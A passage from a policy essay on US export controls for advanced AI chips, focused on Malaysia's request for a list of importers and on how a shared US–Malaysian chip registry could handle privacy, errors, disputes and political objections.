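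Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies led by American firms to propose export packages that combine chips, data storage, AI models and security measures. This separate programme could give the United States another way to ask for cooperation, since a government that wants a complete data centre from an approved group could agree to inspections as part of the deal. But smaller resellers, who are harder to track, would be outside the programme.

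The November 2026 rule instead named five countries. When BIS reviews licence applications, it considers how well each government cooperates, so a promise to cooperate could still help local buyers. But the rule doesn't set out what a government would have to do to get off the list. With a published standard, officials in Kuala Lumpur could show their finance ministry what Malaysia would gain by cooperating. For example, BIS could offer to drop the licence requirement for small purchases after a year in which the country recorded every import and admitted inspectors within two weeks of a request.

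### The list that Malaysia asked for

In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor shipments of Nvidia chips. Zafrul then formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). He warned that the chips passed through many chipmakers, suppliers, server companies and buyers, and said, "Enforcement might sound easy, but it's not" (The Star, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, 2025). Less than four months later, Malaysia began to require export permits (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025).

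More than 20 months after the American request, Malaysia still did not know who was importing the chips. On 30 November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. The next day, he told Parliament that he had also asked the US government for a list of importers. The Straits Times reported that the ministry and customs wanted to use the list to create records in a public registry and find out whether anyone later re-exported the equipment.

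Johari's request is reasonable, since customs officers can't tell which servers have left without knowing which arrived. Malaysia could require importers to register, as it plans to require of data centres, but smugglers would have the same reasons to lie to a Malaysian registry as to an American one. A list from the sellers would let officials catch an importer who bought 300 servers but declared only 100.

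No single organisation has the whole list. Nvidia knows which server makers and large customers bought its chips, and the server makers know who bought the finished machines. Since 19 November, BIS should be receiving licence applications for Malaysian-owned buyers and monthly reports on American-owned ones. It could use these to list new arrivals, but it would need the sellers' records to list the machines already in Malaysia.

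American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Secretary may release them if that is in the national interest. Helping Malaysian customs find smuggled chips would be a good reason to release them. Nvidia would also have to consider its customer contracts, although it could change them for future sales.

An information exchange could have helped track the 27 servers in the Earthmade case. The American manufacturer could have sent BIS their serial numbers, and BIS could have passed them to Malaysian customs before the crates reached Kuala Lumpur. Customs would then have confirmed the servers' arrival and flagged the numbers, so that an officer who scanned one in an outgoing crate would have known to ask for a permit. If officers had seized any of the servers, they could have sent the numbers back to BIS. The Malaysian official who allegedly learned of the diversion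 from a smuggler's email would also have had an agreed channel for reporting it to BIS.

The same case also gives the United States reason to be cautious about sharing information. Nobody has explained why the smuggler wrote to an official, and a corrupt official could sell a list of chip owners or warn a company about an inspection. The United States could first share importers' names, as Johari asked, and add serial numbers and inspection plans once it trusted the people handling them.

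### What a shared registry would have to settle

Johari spoke of a public registry. If that means a list of every owner and address, it would help journalists and suppliers, but thieves and spies could also use it to find the chips. Users need different things from a registry, and most don't need the whole list.

| User | What the registry could show |
|---|---|
| A customs officer who scans a server | Its registered owner, and whether it has permission to leave the country |
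| A BIS analyst | The full history of the chip, including the owner's parent company |
| A company about to buy a used server | Whether the seller is the registered owner |
| A bank or journalist with a serial number | The country in which the owner last registered it |

Bloomberg's reporters could have used the lookup in the last row to find out immediately that the Gigabyte rack was registered in Malaysia, without learning the customer's name.

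Even a limited lookup could leak commercial secrets. A rival could enter thousands of possible serial numbers and count how many were in Brazil. Replacing each number with a hash, a scrambled code that a computer can't easily reverse, would not be enough. If serial numbers had ten digits, a computer that tested a billion a second could try all ten billion in ten seconds. The registry's operators would need to limit the number of searches and record who made them.

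Instead of using a single central database, Malaysia could keep the records for chips in Malaysia and tell BIS about arrivals, departures and any serial numbers BIS asked about. Once a year, the two governments could compare their totals, as the United States and Japan do for nuclear material. This would suit a government that doesn't want to give another country a map of its data centres. But BIS would rely on Malaysia's records between comparisons, so it would want to choose some of the chips for inspection itself.

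Honest owners will make mistakes, and the registry has to treat those owners differently from smugglers. Suppose a registry has 100,000 entries, 2 per cent of them contain an innocent error, and smugglers have moved another 200 chips. That makes 2,200 mismatches, and ten out of every eleven are innocent. A mismatch should therefore lead to a question and perhaps a visit. It shouldn't automatically stop a company's next shipment, because most of the companies affected would have made only an innocent error.

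Owners also need a reason to correct their records. Two recent penalties listed by the Bureau of Industry and Security suggest that reporting one's own violations can reduce the penalty. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, paid about $252 million for unlawful shipments to China through South Korea, twice the value of the goods and the maximum the law allows. Bosch, a German company, reported its own unlawful shipments to Huawei and agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, half the value of the goods. The cases differ in other ways, but a registry could write the same distinction into its rules, and might waive penalties only for owners who correct an entry before anyone asks about it.

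Some registry entries will remain in dispute. A distributor might say it delivered a server to a cloud company, while the cloud company says the server never arrived. The registry should keep both statements with their dates and mark the server as disputed, because deleting either statement would destroy evidence. If the server is in the cloud company's building, inspectors can settle the dispute by switching it on and checking its chips' identities. If nobody can find it, investigators should start with the last company that admits to having had it.

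The two governments may also disagree about what happened. Suppose BIS believes a rack is in Shanghai because of a loan document, but Malaysia thinks the document is forged, as Gigabyte's spokesman suggested it might be. The registry could mark the entry as disputed. BIS could then refuse the company's next licence, and Malaysia could decide separately whether it had enough evidence to prosecute. If BIS alone controlled the entry, Malaysia would have little influence over a record that could ruin a Malaysian company, but a Malaysian veto over changes could protect a smuggler. The company should be able to see the evidence against it, except anything that would expose an informant, and to ask for an inspection by a set date.

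### Why a government might still refuse

A government might object that the scheme would let American officials supervise private companies on its territory. The Fudan University article argues that the draft rule would have led to inspections that turned foreign data centres into something like American "enclaves". The article comes from China, which the controls target, but officials in friendly countries share some of the concern, as the dispute over Malaysia's trade agreement shows.

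A registry under local law would answer much of this objection. Malaysian inspectors could visit Malaysian data centres and give the United States the results the two countries had agreed to share. The objection is harder to answer when the United States also asks for investment. Unlike a chip count, a promise to build data centres in Texas doesn't help to find smuggled chips, so asking for both makes it easier to believe that security is a pretext.

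Governments also have reason to doubt that American policy will last. BIS issued the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind the rule, which it had never enforced. It drafted a different worldwide system in early 2026, withdrew it, and then imposed licence requirements on five countries in November. A country that had passed a law to match either worldwide system would have had to start again.

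The policy on China has changed too. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licences for H200 sales there. The H200 is more powerful than the H100, so a Malaysian prosecutor might have to explain why a trader should go to prison for sending H100s to a Chinese company that might be able to buy H200s legally. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) call the signals mixed and say that the United States has not settled what its controls are meant to achieve. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s.

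Licensed sales, however, come with conditions, including limits on resale and a duty to identify the chips' users, while a smuggler can sell to anyone, including the Chinese military. A country can enforce a permit system even if officials grant some permits. But Tang and Tran also point out that checking how buyers use the chips once they are in China is very hard, so the conditions may make less difference than they appear to. The contradiction is less visible for now because Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by December, but the licensing policy could still bring it back.

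A transit country would be less exposed to these changes if its registry also served domestic purposes. Malaysia wants to know how many GPUs its data centres import and how much electricity they use, whatever the United States decides about the H200. It could keep collecting that information under its own law and adjust only the list of chips that need a permit to leave the country.

The remaining objection is that strict tracking will push buyers towards Chinese chips. Tang and Tran warn that tighter checks on customers can raise a country's fears of espionage and encourage it to rely on computing power it controls. They think each added condition may also shorten the time American companies have any influence over China's AI industry. The same could happen in Southeast Asia, especially in data centres that mainly serve Chinese customers. Johari has already told Malaysian operators that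 the restrictions affect only the most advanced American chips and that they can continue with other chips.

For now, Chinese manufacturers probably can't supply enough chips for this to happen on a large scale. The estimate that Tang and Tran cite implies that China would make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in 2026, and Chinese companies themselves wanted more than that. Beijing was reportedly approving some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, which leaves fewer Chinese chips to export. Chinese chips also have weaker software and are harder to combine into large systems. So for some time, the United States can still offer access to its chips as a valuable reward for cooperation. That access will become less valuable to Malaysia once its operators can buy good enough chips from Huawei without reporting where they keep them.
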